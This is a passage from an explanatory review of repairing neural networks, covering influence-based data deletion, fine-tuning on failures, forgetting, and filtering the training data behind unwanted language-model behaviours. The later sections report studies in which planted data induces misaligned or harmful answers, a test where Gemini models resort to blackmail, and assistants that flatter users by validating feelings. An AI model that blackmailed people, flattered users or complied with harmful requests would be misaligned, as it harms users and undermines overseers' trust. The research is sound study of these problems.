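Many of the photographs that D3M deleted had wrong labels. Young people with gray hair were a common case, and some of them were in fact platinum blond. Jain and colleagues also tried deleting every photograph in the five worst categories, such as those labelled "young" with gray hair or "old" with bushy eyebrows. This raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 75.6% when D3M chose photographs individually. A developer can check a list of categories much more easily than thousands of scores, but here deleting by category achieved less than two-thirds of the gain.

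Developers can also misjudge how many examples to delete. Deleting every photograph with a negative score removed slightly more than was best. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals, so developers who instead keep deleting until they reach a predicted improvement could overshoot by more.

The average over groups gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so it can rise even if total accuracy falls. Jain and colleagues report total accuracy for ImageNet, where they repaired one class at a time:

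| Class and failing group | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Total ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Red wolf, red coat | 22.6% → 52.4% | 63.97% → 63.71% |
| Tench, human present | 78.1% → 86.9% | 63.97% → 63.84% |
| Cauliflower, not cooked | 63.6% → 79.6% | 63.97% → 63.70% |
| Strawberry, not on a plate | 35.6% → 51.9% | 63.97% → 63.88% |

After the cauliflower repair, the model got roughly 4 more of the 50 cauliflower test images right, but its total accuracy fell by 0.27 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, so that fall means about 135 fewer correct answers over the whole test set. Jain and colleagues call the changes in total accuracy insignificant, and they are tiny as percentages. Some of the fall may be chance, since all four repairs are compared with the same baseline figure and retraining alone changes many predictions. If the fall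 is real, the repair makes sense only for a developer who cares far more about cauliflowers than about the other classes.

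## Experiments on fine-tuning: errors repaired and correct predictions broken

Fixing one bug in a program can cause others, so software engineers retest the whole program after each change. Repairing a neural network can likewise break correct predictions, so researchers measure two rates. The repair rate is the share of targeted failures that the repaired model gets right. The break rate is the share of a set of previously correct inputs that it now gets wrong. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, used both rates to compare Arachne, their method for searching directly for better weights, with further training.

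### Searching for weights or training further

Arachne changes only a few of the weights that feed the network's last layer. It picks weights that strongly affect the loss on the failures and contribute heavily to the outputs. It then tries 100 sets of new values at a time, moving each set towards the best ones found so far. A set scores well if it corrects the failures and preserves the correct predictions on 200 training images.

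The comparison method, which the researchers call retraining, starts from the existing weights and trains on the same images. In the main comparison, these were five failures of one kind, such as cats classified as dogs, and the 200 correctly classified images. Retraining is therefore fine-tuning on failures with some replay. The researchers had stopped the original training early to leave plenty of errors, so the classifiers correctly classified only 70% of CIFAR-10 test images and 84% of Fashion-MNIST test images (small pictures of clothes).

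The table gives averages over 30 runs on 10,000 test images. The two accuracy scores follow from the counts and the original accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Errors fixed | Correct predictions broken | Failure accuracy | Maintenance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 549.0 | 452.0 | 18.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | 3.5% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, retraining | 140.8 | 122.1 | 8.8% | 98.5% |
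| Fashion-MNIST, Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | 4.2% | 98.9% |

On CIFAR-10, retraining raised total accuracy by about one point but changed a thousand predictions. It corrected 200 predictions on cat images and broke only 4. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on cars and about 9 on horses, although neither class was a target.

Sohn and colleagues conclude that Arachne's repairs are more focused than retraining. More than half of the CIFAR-10 images that it caused the model to misclassify were dogs, the class that the original model had confused with cats. But Arachne did less damage mainly because it changed fewer predictions overall. For each error it fixed, it broke 0.92 correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and 1.33 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.82 and 0.87 for retraining. The comparison slightly favours retraining, because the researchers stopped it when test accuracy began to fall.

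The official break rates look much better than these counts. Retraining broke about 1% of the 200 correct CIFAR-10 images but 6.5% of the test images that the classifier used to get right. The 200 images were part of the training, so they are a poor test of damage, just as the query failures are a poor test of repair. But the researchers count a run as a failure if it breaks even one of the 200. For birds classified as deer, retraining fixed 75% of the targeted failures and Arachne fixed 44%, yet only 20% of the retraining runs counted as successes, compared with 80% for Arachne.

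A second experiment imitated a model in use. The researchers gave Arachne 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier to repair one after another. It fixed 15, and the break rate was zero because all 200 of the correctly classified images that Arachne checked stayed correct. But accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers, or nearly eight for each repair.

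### Fine-tuning on helpful training examples

Influence scores can also identify training examples that help with a model's failures, and a developer can train the model further on those. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (a different group from the one that designed Newton-update removal) tried this on BERT in *FastIF* (2020). The model had been trained on sentence pairs from MultiNLI to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. They tested it on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on shortcuts such as shared words, and on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models.

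The method takes ten examples of the type the model fails on, finds the ten most helpful training examples for them, and trains the model for one step on those training examples. It repeats this ten times with new examples. An ordinary influence search took over two hours for a single test example. FastIF cut this to about a minute and a half, mainly by scoring only the training examples whose internal representations were most similar to the test example's.

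| Source of the helpful examples | Test | Gain in accuracy | Lead over training on the failure-type examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, the original training set | HANS | over 5.8 points | about 2.5 points |
| HANS training set, new to the model | HANS | over 5.9 points | about 2.8 points |
| ANLI training set, new to the model | ANLI | over 2.7 points | about 1.7 points |

The first row is the most relevant to repair, because the model improved without any new training data except the failure-type examples used for the search. Harmful examples lowered accuracy, so the choice of examples mattered. With new data, even random examples worked reasonably well, so part of the gain in the last two rows must come from simply having examples of the right kind.

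The method failed on Amazon reviews, where neither the helpful examples nor the failure-type examples had much effect. Guo and colleagues suspect that the examples they picked did not represent the test set well. On the HANS cases with shared words, the loss improved but accuracy did not. Guo and colleagues do not report accuracy on MultiNLI after the repair, so readers cannot tell how many correct predictions it broke.

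Their influence scores also suggest when fine-tuning should do better than deletion. For the HANS failures involving shared words, 95% of the training examples they scored were harmful, but the helpful 5% were on average 25 times as influential. Nobody had planted wrong labels in this training set. With so many weakly harmful examples, deletion would have to remove a lot of data, whereas a few helpful examples could provide much of the repair.

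### Correcting one prediction in a few steps

Because influence scores are more reliable for a short fine-tuning run than for full retraining, Schioppa and colleagues used them to correct individual errors within 50 training steps. One method finds the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, changes their labels to the answer the model should have given, and trains on them along with ordinary data. The other trains on the 50 examples that most oppose the prediction, without changing their labels. The baseline relabels random examples whose label matches the wrong prediction.

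For BERT, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, both methods corrected far more errors than the baseline did. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% and took 6% fewer steps. Training on the opposing examples did not work, because only 54% of them had the label that the model needed to learn. With two classes, an example that opposes the wrong answer usually supports the right one, but with ten it may support any of the other nine.

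Both training sets were mostly clean, so relabelling usually replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and fixed the chosen prediction by teaching the model errors about similar examples. Schioppa and colleagues also tested the method on its intended use, with Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. They found 14 misclassified comments for which a highly influential training comment was mislabelled. In one pair, a training comment apologising for a "stupid edit" had been labelled toxic, and the model then misclassified another apology.

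Training on the corrected comment fixed the error in 3.0 steps on average, and 98.1% of other predictions stayed the same. When the researchers instead paired each error with another error's corrected comment, the fix took 5.1 steps on average and 96.3% stayed the same. Using the right comment roughly halved the share of other predictions that changed, though the experiment covered only 14 cases.

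Retention of 98.1% still means that correcting one prediction would change 19 out of 1,000 others. Some of those changes would be improvements, but in a model that is usually right, most would probably be new errors. The experiment also measured success on the same prediction it set out to correct, so it does not show whether similar errors disappeared.

### Forgotten answers in language models

Developers of language models usually compare average scores before and after further training, which hides changes in individual answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks and counted the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

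On multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess before training and a wrong guess after it can look like forgetting. A model that scores 80% with four options probably answers about 73% of the questions correctly without guessing and gets the other 7 points by luck. If it scores 70% after training, the researchers' formula counts 0.067 × 0.30, or 2 points, of the right-to-wrong changes as luck. This correction is probably too small, because a model that is still guessing on those questions will be wrong 75% of the time, not 30%, which would make the figure 5 points.

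Even with the correction, the results depended heavily on the subject. Training base models to follow instructions or to reason step by step improved their mathematics and caused low to moderate forgetting overall, mostly in knowledge and culture. Training on reasoning also improved logic, but the models forgot a lot of cultural knowledge. Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a common remedy, did not reliably help. Some of the loss may be a change in how models answer. For example, a model trained further on computer code followed its answer to a question about the US president with code, which made the answer hard to extract.

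*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models got up to 25% of a benchmark's questions wrong at the end of training after answering them correctly at an earlier checkpoint. This figure overstates forgetting, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time will almost certainly get it right at one of many checkpoints, and will still get it wrong at the last one half the time.

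### Supervised and reinforcement training

Failure fine-tuning normally uses supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce answers someone else supplies. In reinforcement training, the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the correct ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model both ways on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They ran dozens of settings with each method and compared the best tradeoffs.

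Shenfeld and colleagues found that scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed almost constant when a model learned a new task through reinforcement training. Supervised training caused substantial forgetting for the same gains on the new task, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both kinds of training, but they compared finished models whose training data differed. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for both, so their experiment is the better test of the training method.

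The researchers attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's answers. When a question has many good answers, reinforcement training favours those the model was already likely to give, while supervised training pulls it towards whichever answer is in the data. They measured the shift on the new task with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. This shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models.

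The small network had to name any even digit when shown an image of an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. When the researchers chose the labels that required the smallest shift, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement training. A developer can apply this to a language model by having it answer each question several times and training it on its correct answers.

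The digit classifier could not benefit in this way, because a misread 7 has only one correct label and there is no closer one to choose. Sampling also doesn't help with questions that a language model always gets wrong, because it produces no correct answers to learn from. If the same relation holds for repairs, correcting errors the model makes with high confidence should also break the most correct predictions, because the model's probabilities have to change the most.

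### How much old data replay needs

In the replay experiments by Henn and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, half of the fine-tuning data was examples the model should not forget. For language models, a much smaller share may be enough. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* tested shares of pretraining data from 0% to 5% in 1,500 runs, with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and 12 kinds of text. A 1% share prevented most of the forgetting. It hardly changed the loss on the new text, and sometimes lowered it when new text was scarce.

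The paper fits the loss on old text after fine-tuning with

new loss = old loss + A·D^β ÷ ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where D is the amount of new text, N the size of the model and p the share of old data. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. Replay thus reduces the middle term by a factor of (1 + B·p)^α. With the paper's constants and p = 1%, that factor is about 2 for Wikipedia, 5 for computer code and 28 for mathematics problems. The more the new text differs from the old, the more replay tends to help.

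One percent can be very little data. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of old text (a token is a word or part of a word) when its loss on new text was lowest. If there are fewer old tokens and the run is long, training repeats them so often that the model overfits to them too.

These results concern average loss, so the model could still have lost particular facts. They also come from fine-tuning on ordinary text, which rarely contradicts what the model has learned, whereas corrections to its errors do. Even the half-and-half mix that Zhu and colleagues used did not stop the forgetting, so 1% is the lowest share worth trying when repairing a classifier.

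### Fine-tuning as a way to edit facts

Research on changing single facts in language models long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline that caused severe forgetting. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this poor performance to how earlier researchers ran fine-tuning. Those researchers trained on each fact until the model learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. At the end of a run with 1,000 facts, the model gave the right answer for only 51% of the first 200.

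Yang and colleagues returned to the normal practice of making several passes over all the facts. They also used larger batches and trained only a small part of the network, usually one weight matrix in one layer. The results for a model with 8 billion parameters follow, with general ability measured as average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Procedure | Facts changed | Correct when rephrased | General ability |
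|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 57.3% |
| 1,000 facts, one at a time | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 facts, repeated passes | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| 3,000 facts, repeated passes, larger batches, one matrix | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

The full method kept almost all of the model's general ability without replaying any old data, but with lower accuracy on rephrased questions. With 100,000 facts and a model of 72 billion parameters, it changed 99.8% of the facts, and general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. When questions were rephrased, the model gave the new answer only 57.6% of the time.

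Yang and colleagues chose which matrix to train partly by its results on three of the five benchmarks, so the reported results may make the method look slightly better than it is. The average over benchmarks can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. A rephrased question still tests a fact the model was trained on, so it is an easier test than a held-out failure. Learning 3,000 separate facts requires far less generalisation than learning to tell a 1 from a 7.

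### Whether the 2022 penalty was a weak choice

This later work suggests that the early stopping and L2 penalty used by Tanno and colleagues protected correct predictions only weakly. In the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues, three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some large movements did no harm, and some small ones did a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the plain L2 distance, but one of their measures scaled each weight's change by that weight's importance, as EWC does, and even it accounted for only 58% of the variation. Limiting how much the model's answers to old inputs can change would probably protect correct predictions better.

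In the editing experiments by Yang and colleagues, a baseline taken from Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the penalty, changed almost no facts and ruined the model's general ability. Yang and colleagues attribute its failure to change facts to training only on the last token of each answer, rather than to the penalty. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the penalty itself, but they do suggest that restricting training to a few well-chosen weights can protect a large model better than penalising changes to all of them.

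Nobody has repeated the 2022 comparison with these improvements, so the 21-point loss on CIFAR-10 may not be typical of fine-tuning on failures. Small image classifiers will probably still lose some accuracy, though. Even with correct examples mixed in, maintenance accuracy fell by 1.5 to 6.5 points in Sohn and colleagues' retraining runs and by 10 to 14 points in Henn and colleagues' medical models.

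## Language models: deleting the data behind an unwanted behaviour

An image classifier fails by giving the wrong label, but a language model can also fail by flattering its users, giving dangerous advice or favouring one political side. Often there is no single correct answer to check against, so researchers ask the model a fixed set of questions and have a second model, the judge, rate how strongly each answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A repair should lower those ratings. Maintenance here means keeping the model's other abilities, such as following instructions.

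Developers train language models in stages, which changes how deletion works. Pretraining covers a huge amount of general text, and mid-training, which many developers now add, covers selected material such as mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations then turns the model into an assistant. Repeating the first two stages for every repair would cost far too much, so deletion usually means filtering the fine-tuning data and repeating only that stage. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a reason to look there. It traced most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. But if a behaviour comes from pretraining and fine-tuning only brings it out, filtering the fine-tuning data may not remove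 it.

### Seven behaviours of a small assistant

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested this kind of deletion on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They needed to fine-tune it many times, so they built a "speed-run" version that took less compute. They started from the mid-trained model and trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data.

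The speed-run model learned the format of an assistant's answers but was still a weak assistant. A judge rated 49% of its answers as usable, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the officially fine-tuned one.

The researchers chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They wrote 100 test questions for each. Then they scored every training example for each behaviour with four kinds of method:

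| Method | What the score of a training example measures |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | The estimated effect of the example on the behaviour, using gradients and an approximate curvature matrix |
| Activations | Whether fine-tuning changed the model's internal signals on the example in the same way as on questions that elicit the behaviour |
| Probe | How closely the internal signals resemble those of artificial answers that show the behaviour |
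| Judge | The rating that another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, gives after reading the example |

For each method, Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, fine-tuned the mid-trained model again on the rest, and compared the result with random removal. They then repeated the test with 25%.

Deleting 10% of the training examples did not significantly reduce any behaviour except refusal, and was no better than deleting examples at random. Deleting 25% did little more. The model said "your feelings are valid" just as often after the researchers deleted 2,500 examples chosen for this behaviour, even though only about 50 of the 25,000 training examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". For the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers also deleted the data in increasing amounts. The behaviour declined, but no more than when they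 deleted examples at random.

After deletion guided by the probe, the model cited ethical frameworks much less. But it also scored like the mid-trained model on the other six behaviours, so the fine-tuning had probably failed to make it an assistant. Rosser and Lee found more generally that models with lower behaviour scores often gave fewer usable answers. A behaviour score therefore needs a maintenance score beside it to distinguish a repaired assistant from a broken one.

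With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a behaviour that appears in half the answers. The tests could therefore have missed small reductions, but would have detected a repair that removed most of a behaviour.

### The same methods on planted data

The methods might have been bad at finding the responsible examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

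| Examples deleted | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random half | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC influence | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Chosen by activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Chosen by probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Chosen by judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| All the bad examples | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work on this problem. EK-FAC, the method closest to the influence functions in the image experiments, did little better than random removal. Each model gave 800 answers, so the 1.8-point difference could easily be chance. Deletion guided by activations left more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers, which suggests that some bad examples did much more harm than others.

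This test was easier than the main one because half the data was bad, all of the bad data came from one recognisable source, and the researchers deleted exactly as many examples as they had planted. The test shows that the methods can separate financial advice from ordinary conversation, but not that they would find a cause spread thinly over thousands of ordinary examples.

### Why most of the behaviours survived

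Rosser and Lee next fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and then on reasoning and science problems alone. Nearly all the behaviours still appeared, including the habit of presenting both sides and the liberal lean, which coding problems are unlikely to have taught. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after the full fine-tuning, and refusal did not increase. Refusal returned when they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for it to the coding data, so those examples did teach refusal.

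They offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint cues in almost all the data, or the mid-trained model may already have learned what assistants are like, so any training that makes it act as an assistant brings out the whole set of assistant behaviours. They lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3 because its mid-training data already included Tulu 3, a collection of assistant conversations from which the later fine-tuning set partly derives.

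Two further tests support this. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it became more like the fine-tuned model on most behaviours, and matched it on some, without any fine-tuning. They also gave both models the beginnings of answers, cut off just before a behaviour appeared, and asked them to continue. On this test, fine-tuning seemed to have taught only refusal and validating feelings. But deletion removed only refusal, so deleting data doesn't always remove a behaviour that fine-tuning taught.

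Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) found the same resistance in behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemini models sometimes doubt that the year is 2026 or resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned an earlier stage of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. The model acquired both behaviours when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when it was trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other companies' models, so the answers were responsible. Yet dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates barely affected the confusion about dates, and dropping the 540 that involved role play barely affected blackmail.

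Redundancy would explain this. Suppose any 500 of 5,000 similar examples are enough to teach a behaviour. Deleting 2,500 of them still leaves five times as many as it takes. Each example's separate influence is then close to zero, so ranking examples by that influence is little help in choosing what to delete. The additive scores that Tanno and colleagues use have the same problem. Blackmail does seem to have many sufficient causes. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a collection of safety-related requests, and OLMo's answers for the rest, was enough to increase it.

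One reader of the OLMo study compared it to an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted every example that seemed to carry a hidden preference, such as a liking for Catholicism, and the preference still passed to the new model. The reader suspected that cues to a persona are spread throughout the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the researchers replied that the cues may be subtle but meaningful, so that an expert on Catholicism might notice a slight bias in every document. If so, better scoring could identify the cause, but deletion would still have to remove nearly everything.

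Another reader pointed out that OLMo's mid-training data closely resemble its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee had anticipated this problem and repeated two of the tests on a model that had only been pretrained. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings at 10%. This supports their view that earlier training was part of the obstacle, though the improvement was smaller than they expected.

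The most specific objection concerned bold text. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from the training data, and the model used bold as often as before. A reader tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing the markers did reduce bolding if it covered the right examples. The reader thought the original test had changed only the coding examples. The replication also failed to reproduce the original rise in bolding from 29% to 96% after fine-tuning. With the usual chat format, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle mistakes, but it is a good reason not to treat the bold-text result as proof that changing the data never works.

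### A few dozen harmful examples among 41,000

Filtering has done better against planted examples, even when they are rare. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) took 41,573 ordinary conversations and added either 97 harmful answers from the ToxicChat dataset or about 65 from XSTest-Response. They also added more than 120 examples in which an assistant refused a harmful request.

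The researchers scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of a few known harmful examples. Using the model's own harmful outputs as the target worked poorly, because most of the words in a long harmful answer are harmless and outweigh the harmful ones. They therefore had a safety classifier propose fewer than 200 candidates from the training set, and people checked which were harmful. The final version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026), deals with the problem more directly by reducing how much neutral words contribute to the scores.

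In the 2025 experiments, Pan and colleagues deleted the 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. The table gives the share of harmful test requests the model complied with.

| Model and source of harmful examples | Trained on ordinary conversations only | Trained on everything | After deleting the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 66.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest-Response | 0% | 50% | 5% |
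| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 83.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest-Response | 70% | 100% | 15% |

The tests used only 30 ToxicChat requests and 20 from XSTest-Response, so the first row's improvement amounts to two requests. The larger changes are more convincing. Gemma ended up safer than when it was trained without harmful examples, probably because the filtered data still contained most of the refusals. Part of the improvement therefore came from training on those refusals rather than from deleting harmful examples.

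Deletion helped Llama most on XSTest-Response, where it removed about 86% of the harmful examples, compared with about half on ToxicChat. The share removed doesn't fully explain the result, though. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, identified just as many of the harmful XSTest-Response examples, but Llama still complied with 50% of the requests after being retrained without the 100 examples Llama Guard ranked highest. As in the test with financial advice, it seems to matter which harmful examples remain, although 20 requests are too few to be sure.

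Safety classifiers also need categories of harm defined in advance, so Pan and colleagues tried their method on gender bias, which most classifiers do not cover. They added 150 biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, and measured how much more often each model recognised male physicians as physicians than female ones. Deleting the 100 examples their method ranked highest reduced the gap from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama. Deleting 100 examples chosen by general similarity of meaning raised Llama's gap to 0.28.

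This kind of filtering can mistake refusals for harmful examples, because the two differ only in the answer. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and measured how well different methods detected them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS, a gradient method much like the one Pan and colleagues used, scored 0.627. When the ordinary data also contained refusals of similar requests, its score fell to 0.372. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A developer who deletes the examples ranked highest for influence could therefore delete much of the data that teaches the model to refuse.

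### Scoring data against a concept

Influence functions start from one particular output, and they often return examples that merely share its vocabulary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ask instead which examples strengthen a concept. They represent the concept, such as "evil", by a direction v in the model's activations, the internal signals at one layer. If a(x) is the activations for a test input x, the concept's strength is f(x) = v·a(x), and the score of a training example z is

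concept influence(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the ordinary influence formula with the concept's strength in place of the loss on a test answer. A positive score means that training on z strengthens the concept. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.)

The calculation takes as long as ordinary influence, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, so Kowal and colleagues derive faster approximations. The simplest, the vector filter, takes 57 seconds. It drops the gradients and computes v·a(z), which measures how strongly the example itself expresses the concept.

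The first tests used planted data. Each of four datasets was half normal and half bad, and the bad half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or incorrect mathematics. Deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the model's "evil" ratings on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. The vector filter did well on medical advice and opinions but sometimes failed completely on mathematics, because incorrect answers don't look evil. Training only on the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full set, so even within the bad half, some examples contributed more to the behaviour than others.

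Their other test is closer to ordinary practice. It used OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues kept only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest, fine-tuning still raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil rating only to 0.8, about a sixth of the increase with the full data.

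The rating was low to begin with, and the developer had to delete 95% of the data. Some of the improvement may also come from training on less data, since the evil rating rose with the amount of data. The choice of model also matters. Kowal and colleagues used Qwen2 because the newer Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well before fine-tuning, probably because of mid-training. They therefore avoided the situation that Rosser and Lee studied.

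### Planted and natural causes

Planted faults are easier to delete because the planted examples usually share a source, differ visibly from the rest of the data and teach something that the model would not otherwise do. Examples that nobody planted can have the same properties. Refusal in OLMo 3 arose naturally, but it depended on a recognisable set of examples and did not appear after training on code. The toxic conversations in OASST1 are another natural case.

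Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes another naturally occurring case. OLMo 2 became more likely to answer harmful requests during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Repeating the training without the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest reduced the harmful answers, and the probe worked better than rankings by gradients or by a judge. A preference dataset can easily cause such behaviour by accident. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found that Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs made to improve OLMo models, also weakened their resistance to some harmful requests.

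Whether a behaviour comes from a few examples depends on what the examples teach, which a word search measures poorly. The phrase about valid feelings was rare in OLMo's fine-tuning data, but the behaviour persisted after the highest-ranked examples were removed. What the model learned earlier also matters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered papers on biological risks out of the pretraining data. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such papers, the filtered models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge than models that had seen the papers in pretraining. That knowledge is probably hard to learn from unrelated text, whereas a model can learn an assistant's manner from almost any conversation.

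Rosser and Lee's run on coding problems suggests a check that takes little compute. Before scoring any data, developers can fine-tune the model on a narrow set of examples unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears at full strength, deleting a few thousand suspect examples is unlikely to remove it. If it does not appear at all, as with refusal, the search for examples to delete is worthwhile. Bold text and validating feelings fell in between, and deletion did not reduce either, so a partial reduction on this check is weak evidence that deletion will work.

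### The cost of filtering at scale

Developers routinely delete most of the text they collect for pretraining, and the main concern becomes discarding useful data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering is worthwhile when computation is plentiful. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

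Small models did better when trained on most of the filtered sets than on the unfiltered text, however long they trained. But models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words in random order, which still show which words occur together. The smallest model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model began to benefit from these pages after about 11 billion tokens of training, except in the most extreme mixture. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

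The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew quickly with the size of the collection. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a collection of 670 million tokens, but ten passes over one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Developers therefore still have good reason to filter. Fang et al., in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could work better than one pass over a set ten times as large.

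*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal in models that learn from images and captions. A filter that kept about 10% of the data improved average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5% in a short training run, but made the model worse in a long one. By then the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times and had little left to learn from it.

These results are a reason not to delete text merely because it is poor, but they do not apply to examples that teach wrong answers. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They found few such contradictions when they searched Common Crawl for facts from a standard test. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. A 7 labelled as a 1 teaches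 a wrong answer, as the sentence about Copenhagen does, while a badly drawn 7 with the correct label is closer to the scrambled pages.

Average loss is also a poor measure of particular behaviours, and deleting data can weaken an ability that developers want. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on text after a classifier had removed different amounts of toxic material. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity in text written by others.

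## Language models: correcting what examples teach instead of deleting them

Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that deleting suspect examples did no better than random removal for most of the natural behaviours they studied. A developer can instead rewrite the answers in those examples, much as one can relabel an image. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting with deletion on the same examples.

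### The same examples deleted, doubled and rewritten

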